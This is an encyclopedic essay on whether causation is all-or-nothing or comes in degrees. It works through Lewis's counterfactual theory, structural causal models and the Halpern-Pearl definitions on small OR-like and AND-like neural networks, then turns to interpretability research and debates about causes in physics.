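# Binary and graded accounts of causation in continuous systems and neural networks

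## Causes, causal models and neural networks

Causation is the relation between a cause and its effect. Most accounts of it in philosophy and law are binary, so lightning either was a cause of a forest fire or was not. On a graded account, something can be more or less of a cause, or can have more or less causal influence. The choice between the two now matters in practice in interpretability, because researchers there regularly report that some internal part of a neural network causes what the network does. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs.

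A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models and image classifiers, consists of layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier units by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights and leaves few of them at exactly zero, so almost every activation affects the output along some path, usually very slightly. Bleher (2026) notes in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that experimenters who intervene on one neuron at a time therefore find a causal link from each neuron to all the neurons downstream, which merely reproduces the network's wiring diagram. This leaves open what it means to say that one activation caused the output.

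There are exceptions, in which a small change to an input leaves the output exactly the same. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. One unit outputs x1 − x2 and another x2 − x1, with negative results replaced by zero. A third outputs x1 + x2, and the network returns half the total of the three. With inputs 3 and 1, the units output 2, 0 and 4, and the network returns 3. If x2 rises to 1.1, the first unit falls by 0.1, the third rises by 0.1 and the second stays at zero, so the network still returns 3. Trained networks also commonly contain units that output zero for every negative sum, and when one is at zero, a small change upstream has no effect through that unit. The exact cancellation in the example, however, depends on weights of exactly 1 and −1, which training would produce only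 by luck.

### Token causes, type causes and dependence

"Paula's putting poison in the tea caused Victoria to die" is a claim about two particular events. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) give it in *Graded Causation and Defaults* as an example of token causation, also called actual causation. "Smoking causes cancer" is a claim of type causation. It describes a general tendency, so one smoker who never gets cancer does not refute it.

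Claims about neural networks take both forms. A researcher may claim that an activation caused the model's answer to a particular prompt, or that raising the activation tends to produce answers of that sort. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a closely related distinction using the example of refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. If overwriting the activations in one layer raises the refusal rate over a large set of prompts, that average effect does not show that the same change would have turned one particular harmful answer into a refusal. Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the reported evidence allowed. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments, but the word "cause"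 in an abstract is still a poor guide to which kind of claim the experiments support.

Accounts of token causation usually start from counterfactual dependence, which means that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Lawyers call such a cause a but-for cause. David Hume stated the idea in 1748, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", but did not develop it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis first turned it into a full theory in 1973.

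Lewis added two restrictions that still matter. First, the events must be distinct. A person who had not said "Hello" would not have said "Hello" loudly, but saying it did not cause saying it loudly. Second, the reasoning must not run backwards in time. Someone who supposes that Paula never poisoned the tea should keep the earlier past as it was, and not infer that she and Victoria had always been friends. For Lewis in 1973, dependence was enough for causation but not required, because an event could also cause another through a chain of intermediate events, each dependent on the one before.

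### Structural causal models

A structural causal model turns counterfactuals of this kind into something a person can calculate. It consists of variables and, for each variable that the model is meant to explain, an equation that gives its value from the values of its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and there are three equations:

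- gas level = gas connected × knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on the grill

The remaining variables are exogenous, meaning their values come from outside the model. If the gas is connected, the knob is set to 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing that variable's equation with a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. Setting the flame to 1 this way gives rare meat but leaves the gas level at 3, because changes travel only from causes to effects. As Halpern and Hitchcock point out, the equality signs are therefore closer to assignment statements in a computer program than to equality signs in algebra.

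Their example is a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning (L) and an arsonist's match (M), each either present (1) or absent (0). If either source is enough, the equation for the fire is FF = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, the equation is FF = min(L, M). A diagram with arrows from causes to effects is the same in both cases, so the arrows show which variables the fire depends on but not how it depends on them.

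Even the full set of equations is not enough to identify the token causes. Suppose that Suzy throws a rock at a window while Billy stands by holding one. The window breaks if either throws, so the model has an arrow from Billy's variable to the window's, but nobody would call his standing there a cause of the breakage. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish a causal model, which encodes what would happen under interventions, from a definition of actual causation, which is a further rule that picks out causes from that information and from what in fact happened. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed one such rule, which many later writers have taken as their starting point.

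### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

The further rule would be easy to state if token causes were simply but-for causes, but the standard counterexample, from the philosopher Ned Hall, suggests they are not. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Nearly everyone judges that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and that Billy's did not. Yet the shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw, because if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

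This is preemption: one cause produces the effect while a backup stands ready that would have produced it otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy models it with five yes-or-no variables. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit, and BS whether the bottle shatters:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

When Suzy and Billy both throw, SH is 1, BH is 0 and BS is 1. If an intervention sets ST to 0, SH falls to 0, BH rises to 1 and BS stays at 1. This is a case of preemption because, in the equation for BH, Suzy's hit prevents Billy's.

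Lewis's chains of dependence do not make Suzy's throw a cause of the shattering. Her rock in mid-flight depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on her rock in mid-flight, because Billy's rock is also in the air by then. The chains do work for what Lewis called early preemption, where the backup process never gets going. In a standard example, one assassin holds his fire when he sees another pull the trigger. Once the bullet is in flight, the first assassin is no longer going to shoot, so the victim's death does depend on the bullet. Partly out of dissatisfaction with his treatment of cases like Hall's, Lewis later turned to influence, a relation that also covers how and when an effect occurs.

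In overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same instant, and either would have been enough alone. Neither throw interferes with the other, so the model needs only B for Billy's throw, S for Suzy's and W = max(B, S) for the breakage. Again, the breakage does not depend on either throw by itself. Philosophers disagree about whether each throw is a cause. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory because they elicit no clear judgement, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Suzy's throw as an actual cause here, as in preemption.

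Both patterns are easy to build from network units. A negative weight lets one unit suppress another, as Suzy's hit prevents Billy's. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of overdetermination in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy a binary input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If either node alone is held at 0, the output still equals X. A description that mentions only A, or only B, therefore fits the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly. An experimenter can find what such a description omits by intervening on single nodes. For example, forcing A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, but the description that mentions only B predicts 0. Overdetermination is also half of Mueller's objection to counterfactual methods in interpretability in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024).

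### A trained network as a causal model

A causal model of a grill or a forest simplifies the real system. The grill's equations, for instance, leave out oxygen and assume that there is enough of it. A trained network needs no such modelling step, because its own arithmetic already has the form of a structural causal model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small network as H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2). The input X is exogenous, the hidden activations H1 and H2 and the output Y are the variables to be explained, and the functions f1, f2 and f3, with their trained weights, are the equations. The network has no internal randomness, so the same input and intervention always yield the same output.

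The model is also complete, in Mueller's sense that the graph fully explains how any valid input becomes an output, with no background condition like oxygen left out. It doesn't include the training data that produced the weights or the people who chose that data, so explaining why the network came to be this way needs another model. The experimenter can carry out any intervention the model allows by running the network on an input, overwriting a number partway through, and letting the later layers compute as usual. Examples include setting an activation to zero and patching, where the new value comes from the same network's run on a different input. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and manipulate every small variable in a network "with perfect precision and accuracy".

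Neural networks are unusually well suited to comparing theories of causation, because researchers can change an activation and rerun the network to see what the output would have been. In history or medicine, two people who disagree about a cause may disagree about what would have happened otherwise. If they agree on what would have happened in a network but still disagree about whether an activation caused the output, the dispute is about what "cause" means or which comparison matters.

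Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, Y is a causal parent of X if there is some setting of all the other variables under which some change in Y changes X. The definition is binary, and a weight of one millionth can satisfy it as well as a weight of ten, so the bare causal structure is not very informative. This is Bleher's complaint in formal terms. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, but say that a list of them gives nobody any understanding.

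Researchers can run any intervention on a neural network, but not every intervention is informative. In the network whose nodes A and B both copy the input, the two nodes always agree, so setting A to 0 while B stays at 1 creates a state that no input could produce. Bleher warns that such states regularly result from setting activations to zero, which may also disturb several functions of the network at once. He proposes instead changing the input step by step so that the chosen activations shrink, which keeps the network in states it can reach by itself. However, this also changes many other activations, so the experiment tests something different from an intervention on the chosen activations alone.

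Joshi and colleagues are even more sceptical about single cases, and call counterfactual claims about one prompt "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems too pessimistic for a claim about a named activation on a recorded input. The network is deterministic, so an experimenter can test the claim by running the same input again with that activation changed. Their caution is more justified when the claim is about a concept such as honesty, because someone must first show which activations represent the concept. They are also right that anyone making a counterfactual claim must say what stays fixed. After zeroing one unit, an experimenter can let all the later units respond or keep some of them at their original values. In Suzy's case that choice determines whether the bottle breaks, and both versions are easy to compute.

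Measured effects are also limited as evidence of where a mechanism is located. *Dead Salmons* distinguishes a component's effect, which has a unique value for a given network and intervention, from the claim that the mechanism is located in that component. Measuring the effect does not settle this claim when parallel pathways could perform the same function.

### What "graded" can describe

Writers on this subject use "graded" and its relatives for several different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

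Variables can have degrees without causation itself having degrees. The grill's knob has four settings, and an activation can take any value in a range. But "The knob's being at 3 caused the meat to be well done" is a yes-or-no claim about a many-valued variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mostly uses variables with finitely many values for simplicity, but warns that continuous ones sometimes make an important difference.

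The size of an effect also comes in degrees. Asiaee's measure for patching uses a score for the behaviour of interest, recorded on a clean prompt, on a corrupted version of the prompt, and on the corrupted version with some clean activations copied in. The recovery is the patched score minus the corrupted score, divided by the clean score minus the corrupted score, and clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score 0 and the patched score 3, the patch recovers 0.75 of the behaviour. A defender of a binary account can accept this number, because on such an account a cause with a large effect and a cause with a small one are equally causes.

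A stronger idea is that the causal relation itself has degrees. In Halpern and Hitchcock's version, one event can be more of a cause than another because of how normal or abnormal it is. For example, some flowers die in a hot, dry spell while their owner is away and the neighbour fails to water them. They would have lived if the weather had been different or if the neighbour had watered them. Every variable is binary, and either change would have made the same difference, a live plant instead of a dead one. People still rank the two causes differently, and Halpern and Hitchcock let the ranking vary with what a person regards as normal. The relation can therefore be graded when the variables and effects are not, and continuous activations do not directly imply that causation comes in degrees.

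Confidence that a causal relation holds is different again. For one input and one intervention there is nothing to be unsure of, since the network is deterministic. Uncertainty enters when a researcher samples some inputs and draws a conclusion about all the others. By the simplest bound that Asiaee gives, it takes 738 runs to pin down an average recovery to within 0.05 either way at 95 per cent confidence. A researcher can be almost certain of a minute effect, or have only a shaky estimate of a large one. (Geiger and colleagues grade yet another thing, how closely a simplified explanation matches the network it describes.)

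Continuous values are also distinct from continuous time. The networks discussed so far have real-valued activations, but they compute in a fixed number of discrete steps, one layer at a time. A lamp that is either on or off, but can switch at any instant, has discrete values in continuous time. A swinging pendulum is continuous in both respects.

### Two small networks

Two networks, small enough to check with a pocket calculator, show concretely where the competing accounts differ. Each has two units, a1 and a2, and one output, y = s(z). The function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and its input z is called the logit.

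The OR-like network is y = s(4a1 + 4a2 − 2), and the AND-like network is y = s(4a1 + 4a2 − 6). In the actual case, both units are on (a1 = a2 = 1). Each unit's actual value is compared with a reference value of 0.

| Units on | OR-like: logit | OR-like: output | AND-like: logit | AND-like: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 0.998 | 2 | 0.881 |
| One | 2 | 0.881 | −2 | 0.119 |
| Neither | −2 | 0.119 | −6 | 0.002 |

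The networks' names come from the forest fire example. When rounded to the nearest whole number, the outputs of the OR-like network reproduce FF = max(L, M), and those of the AND-like network reproduce FF = min(L, M). Before rounding, no output reaches exactly 0 or 1. The two networks have the same weights and differ only in bias. Neither unit acts on the other, so unlike Suzy's rock, neither can preempt the other. Both networks are deterministic, so activations that give an output of 0.881 always give 0.881, although users of a real network might read that number as a probability.

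Every comparison drawn from the table depends on the reference value. The only alternative to Suzy throwing is her not throwing, but a unit with value 1 could instead have had a value of 0, 0.5 or 0.99. Lowering one unit of the OR-like network from 1 to 0 reduces the output from 0.998 to 0.881, while lowering it to 0.5 reduces the output only to 0.982.

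## What all-or-nothing definitions say about continuous variables

Lewis's 1973 analysis defines causation through chains of dependence between events, which either occur or do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, to test whether an event e depends on an event c. The statement "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" is true if some world with neither c nor e is closer to the actual world than any world with e but not c.

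Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, translates Lewis's account into structural causal models. X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if these are the actual values and some intervention that changes the value of X also changes the value of Y. Lewis's chains become chains of but-for causes.

Applying this to the two example networks requires choosing an event. Let the effect be that y is above 0.5, and let each unit have either its actual value of 1 or its reference value of 0. In the AND-like network, turning off one unit lowers y from 0.881 to 0.119, so each unit is a but-for cause. In the OR-like network, turning off one unit lowers y from 0.998 to 0.881, which is still above 0.5, so neither unit is a but-for cause.

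Chains of but-for causes do not help with overdetermination when every variable is yes-or-no. Hitchcock invites readers to confirm, for instance, that adding a variable for Suzy's rock in flight changes nothing. Adding a continuous intermediate variable does change the result, but does not improve it. In the OR-like network, a1 = 1 is a but-for cause of the logit being 6, because the logit would otherwise have been 2. The logit's being 6 is a but-for cause of y being above 0.5, because some other logit, such as −1, would have put y below 0.5. The chain therefore makes a1 a cause of y being above 0.5, but the same reasoning would also count a third active unit with a weight of −1 as a cause, even though that unit pulled y down.

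The philosopher Douglas Ehring gave an everyday example of the same problem. Jones puts potassium salts in a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame and the purple flame caused the ignition, yet the salts did not cause the ignition. Cei Maslen argues that the two steps involve different comparisons. The salts made the flame purple instead of yellow, but the ignition depended on there being a flame at all. Likewise, a1 made the logit 6 instead of 2, but a logit of 2 would still have put y above 0.5.

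### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's definition dispenses with chains. It applies the but-for test under special circumstances, called contingencies, in which some other variables are set by hand. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. A candidate cause is the value of one variable, or the values of several together, and it must meet three conditions:

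- **AC1:** The candidate cause and the effect both actually happened.
- **AC2:** Under some permitted contingency, giving the candidate cause a different value removes the effect.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

AC3 removes padding. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing did not.

The versions differ only in AC2. In the 2001 version, a contingency can give other variables values that they did not actually have. If Billy does not throw, for example, the shattering of the bottle depends on Suzy's throw. Supposing that Suzy does not throw would likewise make Billy's throw a cause, so AC2 has a second part. With the candidate cause at its actual value, the effect must still occur under the contingency, even if any of the remaining variables are returned to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition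 because the bottle does not shatter if Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock misses, as it actually did.

The 2001 and 2005 versions give different results for a case in which a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots another gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death because it would have made the difference if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version requires the effect to occur even when only part of that contingency is in place. If C does not shoot and B acts as B actually did, the prisoner lives, so A's loading the gun is not a cause.

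Halpern's 2015 version simplifies the rule so that a contingency can only hold other variables at their actual values. Billy's rock actually missed, so one can hold that miss fixed and suppose that Suzy does not throw. The bottle then survives, which makes her throw a cause. No permitted contingency makes Billy's throw a cause, and AC2 no longer needs its second part. Every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions. Halpern also proves that anything that is even part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the other two. He does not think anyone can prove a definition right, and he defends his own as useful.

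Under all three versions, each unit in the AND-like network is a cause of y being above 0.5. The versions differ on the OR-like network. The earlier versions allow a2 to be set to 0, and y is then 0.881 with a1 on and 0.119 with a1 off, so a1 is a cause. By symmetry, so is a2. Under the 2015 version, a2 can only be held at 1, so turning off a1 alone does not bring y down to 0.5 or below. Turning off both units lowers y to 0.119, so the pair is the cause and each unit is only part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense, so the difference between the versions is smaller than it looks. The 2015 version has the advantage of distinguishing the two networks, which the earlier versions treat alike.

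### Moving the cutoff

If the effect in the OR-like network is instead that y is above 0.9, each unit is a but-for cause, because y is 0.998 with both units on and 0.881 with one off. The weights, bias and activations are the same as before. The table gives the results under the 2015 version for three cutoffs, again with 0 as the only alternative to 1.

| Effect | Cause in the OR-like network | Cause in the AND-like network |
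|---|---|---|
| y above 0.05 | None | The pair |
| y above 0.5 | The pair | Each unit |
| y above 0.9 | Each unit | None (y is only 0.881) |

The AND-like network with a cutoff of 0.05 gives the same result as the OR-like network with a cutoff of 0.5. The OR-like network with a cutoff of about 0.982 is equivalent to the AND-like network with a cutoff of 0.5, because in both cases the effect occurs when 4a1 + 4a2 is greater than 6. Whether two units overdetermine an effect or are both needed for it therefore depends on the cutoff as well as the network.

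The classification also changes abruptly with the cutoff. Neither unit of the OR-like network is a but-for cause at a cutoff of 0.88, but both are at 0.89, even though turning off a unit lowers y by the same amount in both cases.

Halpern's framework requires some choice of this kind. It builds effects out of statements that a variable has a certain value and, for simplicity, assumes that each variable has finitely many values. Researchers who apply the definition to continuous systems usually make them discrete first. In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) looked for the responses of a learned controller that caused a system to violate a requirement. Treating every possible input as a variable would have produced infinitely many variables, so they divided the inputs and outputs into cells. Their algorithm halves the cells until each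 input cell maps into a single output cell and the simplified controller produces the same result in simulation as the original. They assume that a small enough change to the controller would not alter whether the system meets the requirement, and expect this to fail only for a controller exactly on the boundary between meeting and violating it. This assumption is reasonable when an engineer has already fixed the requirement, but it doesn't help when people disagree about where the boundary should be.

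Halpern has another way to represent differences that a single cutoff hides. When either lightning or a match is enough to start a forest fire, the fire may still be more intense with both. He adds three yes-or-no variables for whether the fire comes from lightning alone, the match alone, or both together. When both occur, the first two variables are 0. If they are held at 0 and the lightning is removed, there is no fire, so under the 2015 version the lightning becomes a full cause, not just part of one. Halpern considers this a good result, since someone who includes these variables presumably cares how the fire came about.

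The same addition would make each unit of the OR-like network a cause of y being above 0.5. The network's own intermediate variable, the logit, does not have this effect, because holding it at 6 keeps y at 0.998 whatever the units' values. A trained network comes with a complete causal model, but whether a unit counts as a cause can still depend on variables the analyst adds.

### What counts as the absence of an activation

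Unlike Suzy's throw, an activation of 1 has more than one alternative. In the AND-like network with a2 on, y is 0.119 when a1 is 0, 0.881 when a1 is 1, and 0.998 when a1 is 2. An activation of 1 therefore raises the output compared with 0 and lowers it compared with 2.

Hitchcock (1996) argues in *Farewell to Binary Causation* that most theories compare a case where the cause C is present with a case where it is absent, as if C could be absent in only one way. He attributes many of the standard counterexamples to this assumption, and would make every causal claim relative to a stated alternative. By "binary" he means that the relation has two places, one for the cause and one for the effect, not that it is all-or-nothing. His own relation has a third place for the alternative, but a claim with all three places filled is still simply true or false.

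In *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, Hitchcock illustrates the proposal with a golfer who slices her drive, so that the ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole. The slice caused the hole-in-one compared with not swinging at all, but compared with hitting the ball squarely, the ball went in despite the slice. Hitchcock denies that either comparison is objectively the correct one. The proposal also explains why emphasis can change whether a causal claim is true. If the police arrest Susan for stealing a bicycle, her *stealing* the bicycle caused the arrest, since buying it would not have. But her stealing the *bicycle* did not cause the arrest if the police would also have arrested her for stealing something else.

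For a continuous variable, the natural extension is to consider all the alternative values together. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, holds that causal claims convey information about a function that gives the probability of the effect for each value of the cause. In the AND-like network with a2 on, the deterministic counterpart of this function is the curve y = s(4a1 − 2). The claim "The activation of 1 raised the output compared with 0" describes two points on that curve.

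When no alternative to the actual value is stated, the older definitions supply one by rules that work badly for continuous variables. Lewis's test uses the closest possibilities in which a1 is not exactly 1. In those, a1 is 0.999 or even closer to 1, and y stays above 0.5 in both networks. Taken literally, the test therefore implies that a1 being exactly 1 did not cause y to be above 0.5, even in the AND-like network. A follower of Lewis could answer that the cause is the unit being on, not its exact value, but "on" would then need its own cutoff.

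Halpern's definition allows the alternative value to be any value the model permits. In the OR-like network with a2 at 1, y falls below 0.5 once a1 is below −0.5. Neither activation is a but-for cause if the units can only output values from 0 to 1, but each is if the units use the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, even with the same weights and the same actual activations.

In an election example that Halpern takes from Livengood, adding a permitted value changes which votes count as causes. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the earlier versions of the definition, A's 17 voters are causes of the victory and B's two voters are not. If there is also a third candidate, C, for whom nobody votes, B's voters become causes of A's victory too. If eight of A's voters had switched to C, A would have had nine votes and C eight. If one of B's voters had then also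 chosen C, A and C would have tied, so the earlier versions count that voter's choice of B as a cause of A's victory. Halpern's 2015 version avoids this result because A's voters did not actually switch. It still lets the variable being tested as a cause take any permitted value, so it does not avoid the tanh problem.

### When almost everything is a cause

If the effect is the exact output, no cutoff is needed. In both example networks, any change to either unit changes y at least slightly, so each unit is a but-for cause and the test no longer distinguishes the OR-like network from the AND-like one. In a trained network, almost every activation with a path to the output becomes a cause, including those whose contribution is too small to mention.

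Lewis rejected a similar move, treating events as fragile, so that a shattering at a slightly different moment would have been a different event. Suzy's throw is then a but-for cause of the shattering that actually happened. But if a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner also becomes a cause of his death, because without it he would have died sooner and in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis objected that treating all events like this would create many spurious dependences. An event described as "the output was 0.9975274" is about as fragile as a death at an exact moment.

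There are exceptions, such as the exact cancellation in Geiger and colleagues' small network. A more common exception involves units that replace negative results with zero. Suppose a unit b outputs 2a − 5, or zero if this is negative, and a is 1. Then b and its derivative with respect to a are both 0, so a small change to a has no effect through b. If b is the only route from a to the output, a has no local effect on the output. But raising a to 3 would make b equal to 1. A but-for cause needs only one permitted alternative that changes the output, so a = 1 is still a cause of the exact output if the model allows a to reach 3. The inactive unit may also be a cause, because overwriting its zero with a positive number normally changes the output.

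Rounding produces further exceptions. In the common 32-bit number format, neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. Adding an active unit with a weight of one millionth to the OR-like network would change y by about 0.0000000025, so the stored output would usually stay the same. These exceptions depend on how the computer happens to store numbers, which is a poor basis for deciding what causes what.

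A cutoff does not always exclude such minor contributors. Suppose the OR-like network has a third unit, a3, with an actual value of 1 and a weight of 0.04. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, a contingency can set a2 to 0 and a1 to 0.495. The logit is then −0.02 without a3 and 0.02 with it, so a3 determines whether y is above 0.5. The second part of AC2 also holds, because returning a1 or a2 to 1 only raises y. The third unit is therefore a cause of y being above 0.5, although it actually raised the logit only from 6 to 6.04. The same argument works for any positive weight. It does not work if a1 and a2 can only be 0 or 1, because none of those settings brings the logit close enough to zero. Under the 2015 version, a3 is not part of any cause of y being above 0.5.

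*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) proposes a more restrictive definition for continuous systems that takes account of context-specific independence, where a variable matters in some states but not in others. The earlier relation between a and b is an example, since a matters to b only above 2.5. Strict independence of this kind could exclude units that act only through an inactive unit, but not an active unit with a tiny weight, because that unit does make a difference.

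### Whether the definitions are at fault

A defender of the all-or-nothing definitions can say that cutoffs and contrasts are part of the question, not the definition. If a charity with a target of £1,000,000 raises £1,000,050, a donation of £100 was a but-for cause of its reaching the target, but not of its raising more than £500,000. Nobody would conclude from this that the idea of a cause is flawed. "Why is y above 0.5?" and "Why is y above 0.9?" are likewise different questions, and can have different answers for the same network. Golfers who disagree about whether a slice caused a hole-in-one may have different alternatives in mind.

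Many uses of neural networks also involve a cutoff. A classifier reports the category with the highest score, and a bank may reject every applicant whose risk score is above a certain number. In these cases the event is real and has consequences, and an explanation of the decision should take into account the rule that produced it.

Lewis's view also offers an answer to the excess of causes. He thought that any event has many causes, most of them not worth mentioning. If someone's flowers die for lack of water, their death depends on the Queen's failure to water them as much as on the gardener's. On his view both failures are causes, and people mention only the gardener's because the Queen's is irrelevant to what they want to know. Similarly, a network's output could have billions of causes, and the researcher would have to select the relevant ones.

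The reply shows that the definitions are consistent. It is less convincing where no cutoff exists in practice, for example when a researcher wants to know what made a model more confident. A cutoff of 0.5 would then be a sharp division that corresponds to nothing in the network or its use. Lewis's answer also doesn't explain how to select among the units that count as causes. People single out the gardener because watering the flowers was the gardener's job, but units have no comparable responsibilities. The obvious way to select among them is by the size of their effects, so the explanation needs degrees even if causation does not.

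Graded accounts also need a contrast, so this need is not an argument for them. In the AND-like network, the effect of a1 being 1 is a rise of 0.762 compared with a1 being 0, and a fall of 0.117 compared with a1 being 2. A researcher who reports these numbers avoids the cutoff but still has to choose which alternative value to compare with.

### Computing the causes of a prediction

Strobel, Azeem and Leue showed in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (August 2026) that a computer can find every actual cause of a network's prediction when the variables are yes-or-no and the cutoff is fixed. They use Halpern's 2015 version of the definition of actual cause. Their candidate causes are the network's inputs, and a separate causal model describes how those inputs affect one another.

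The running example is a network that estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default. It has five yes-or-no inputs: high income, negative cashflow, high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. One applicant has the first three but not the last two. The network outputs 0.66, and the bank classifies anyone at 0.5 or above as high risk. Removing the high expenses lowers the score to 0.41, so they are a cause of the high-risk classification. Removing only the negative cashflow would leave the score at 0.5 or above, because in the causal model this change would give the applicant unsecured exposure. The score falls below 0.5 if unsecured exposure is held at its actual value, so negative cashflow is also a cause, with the fixed exposure as the contingency. If the bank's cutoff were 0.4, high expenses would no longer be a cause by themselves.

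An exhaustive search has to test every set of inputs under every contingency, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Strobel and colleagues start with single inputs and move on to larger sets, skipping any set that contains a cause they have already found. For each candidate, they calculate a range that must contain the network's output, regardless of which other inputs stay fixed and which respond to the change. If the whole range is on the original side of the cutoff, no contingency can make the candidate a cause, and the search drops it. If the whole range is on the other side, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the algorithm picks an input whose behavior is still open and calculates two new ranges, one with that input fixed and one with it responding.

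On artificial test problems with a 180-second time limit, the algorithm completed every run with up to 28 input variables, while an exhaustive search began to time out at 22. A third of the algorithm's runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. With ten input variables, increasing the neural network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units barely changed the running time.

In these tests, the effect was the output staying within 0.3 of its actual value. Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7 per cent had more than one minimal cause. Another 18.3 per cent had none, because no combination of inputs could move the output out of that range. The tolerance of 0.3 is another cutoff, and Strobel and colleagues say that what counts as the effect is a modelling choice. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the effect approaches the exact output and more inputs become causes.

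They also trained a network to flag households for benefit-error reviews in the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. The algorithm took a median of 4.6 seconds per flagged household, compared with 43 seconds for exhaustive search. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9 per cent of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model. Even 23 causes are a lot for a person to take in, and the definition does not rank them.

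The guarantee of finding every cause holds only if the causal model of the inputs is correct. It also does not cover a network's internal activations, which are continuous and far more numerous than the inputs. Strobel and colleagues note that with continuous variables the search is no longer finite, and that someone would have to specify which interventions to allow and what makes a cause minimal. A minimal cause might be the one with the fewest variables or the one requiring the smallest change, and these need not be the same.

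## Systems that change continuously in time

Unlike the two example networks, most systems in physics change continuously in time as well as in value. Physicists describe them with equations that relate quantities at each instant. For over a century, some philosophers have argued that such equations make the idea of a cause unnecessary.

### Whether physics needs causes

Bertrand Russell (1912) wrote that physics had stopped looking for causes because "there are no such things", and he called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". According to Lipkind's *Russell on the Notion of Cause* (1979), Russell thought that causal laws give way to other laws once a science succeeds. His example was gravitational astronomy, in which Newton's theory gives each body's acceleration as a function of the masses and positions of the others. An astronomer can use this function without calling anything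 a cause.

Kistler (2025) sets out two arguments for this view in *Metaphysics of Causation*. People usually think of causes as local, but in classical mechanics what happens at one place depends on the state of the whole universe. People also think that causes produce effects and not the reverse, but the classical equations work equally well in both directions of time. An astronomer can use a planet's position and velocity today to calculate where it was last year as easily as where it will be next year.

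The philosopher of science John Norton (2024) gives a modern version in *The Metaphysics of Causation*. He asks whether a general principle of causation restricts what a science can discover. Philosophers and scientists have often proposed such restrictions, and later science has overturned them. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, yet his theory of gravity became the standard example of action at a distance. Nineteenth-century writers equated causation with determinism, which quantum theory then contradicted. If a principle restricts nothing, "cause" is only a label. For instance, Ohm's law states that voltage equals current times resistance. Describing the voltage as pushing the current through the wire makes the law easier to grasp but adds no fact to it. In an earlier paper, Norton (2003) wrote that causes are as real as caloric, the fluid that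 physicists once took heat to be. Describing heat as a fluid still works under limited conditions.

Norton nevertheless accepts one use of the label "cause". On the interventionist account, which he takes from the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would regularly change Y. Identifying causes in this sense is useful because people learn what they can manipulate to get a result. Norton would not extend the account to cases where nobody can intervene, such as the currents in the Earth's core that produce its magnetic field. This restriction is a serious drawback, since geologists seem to be saying something true when they say that shifting plates cause earthquakes. Norton replies that the word "cause" adds nothing to what we already know from geology.

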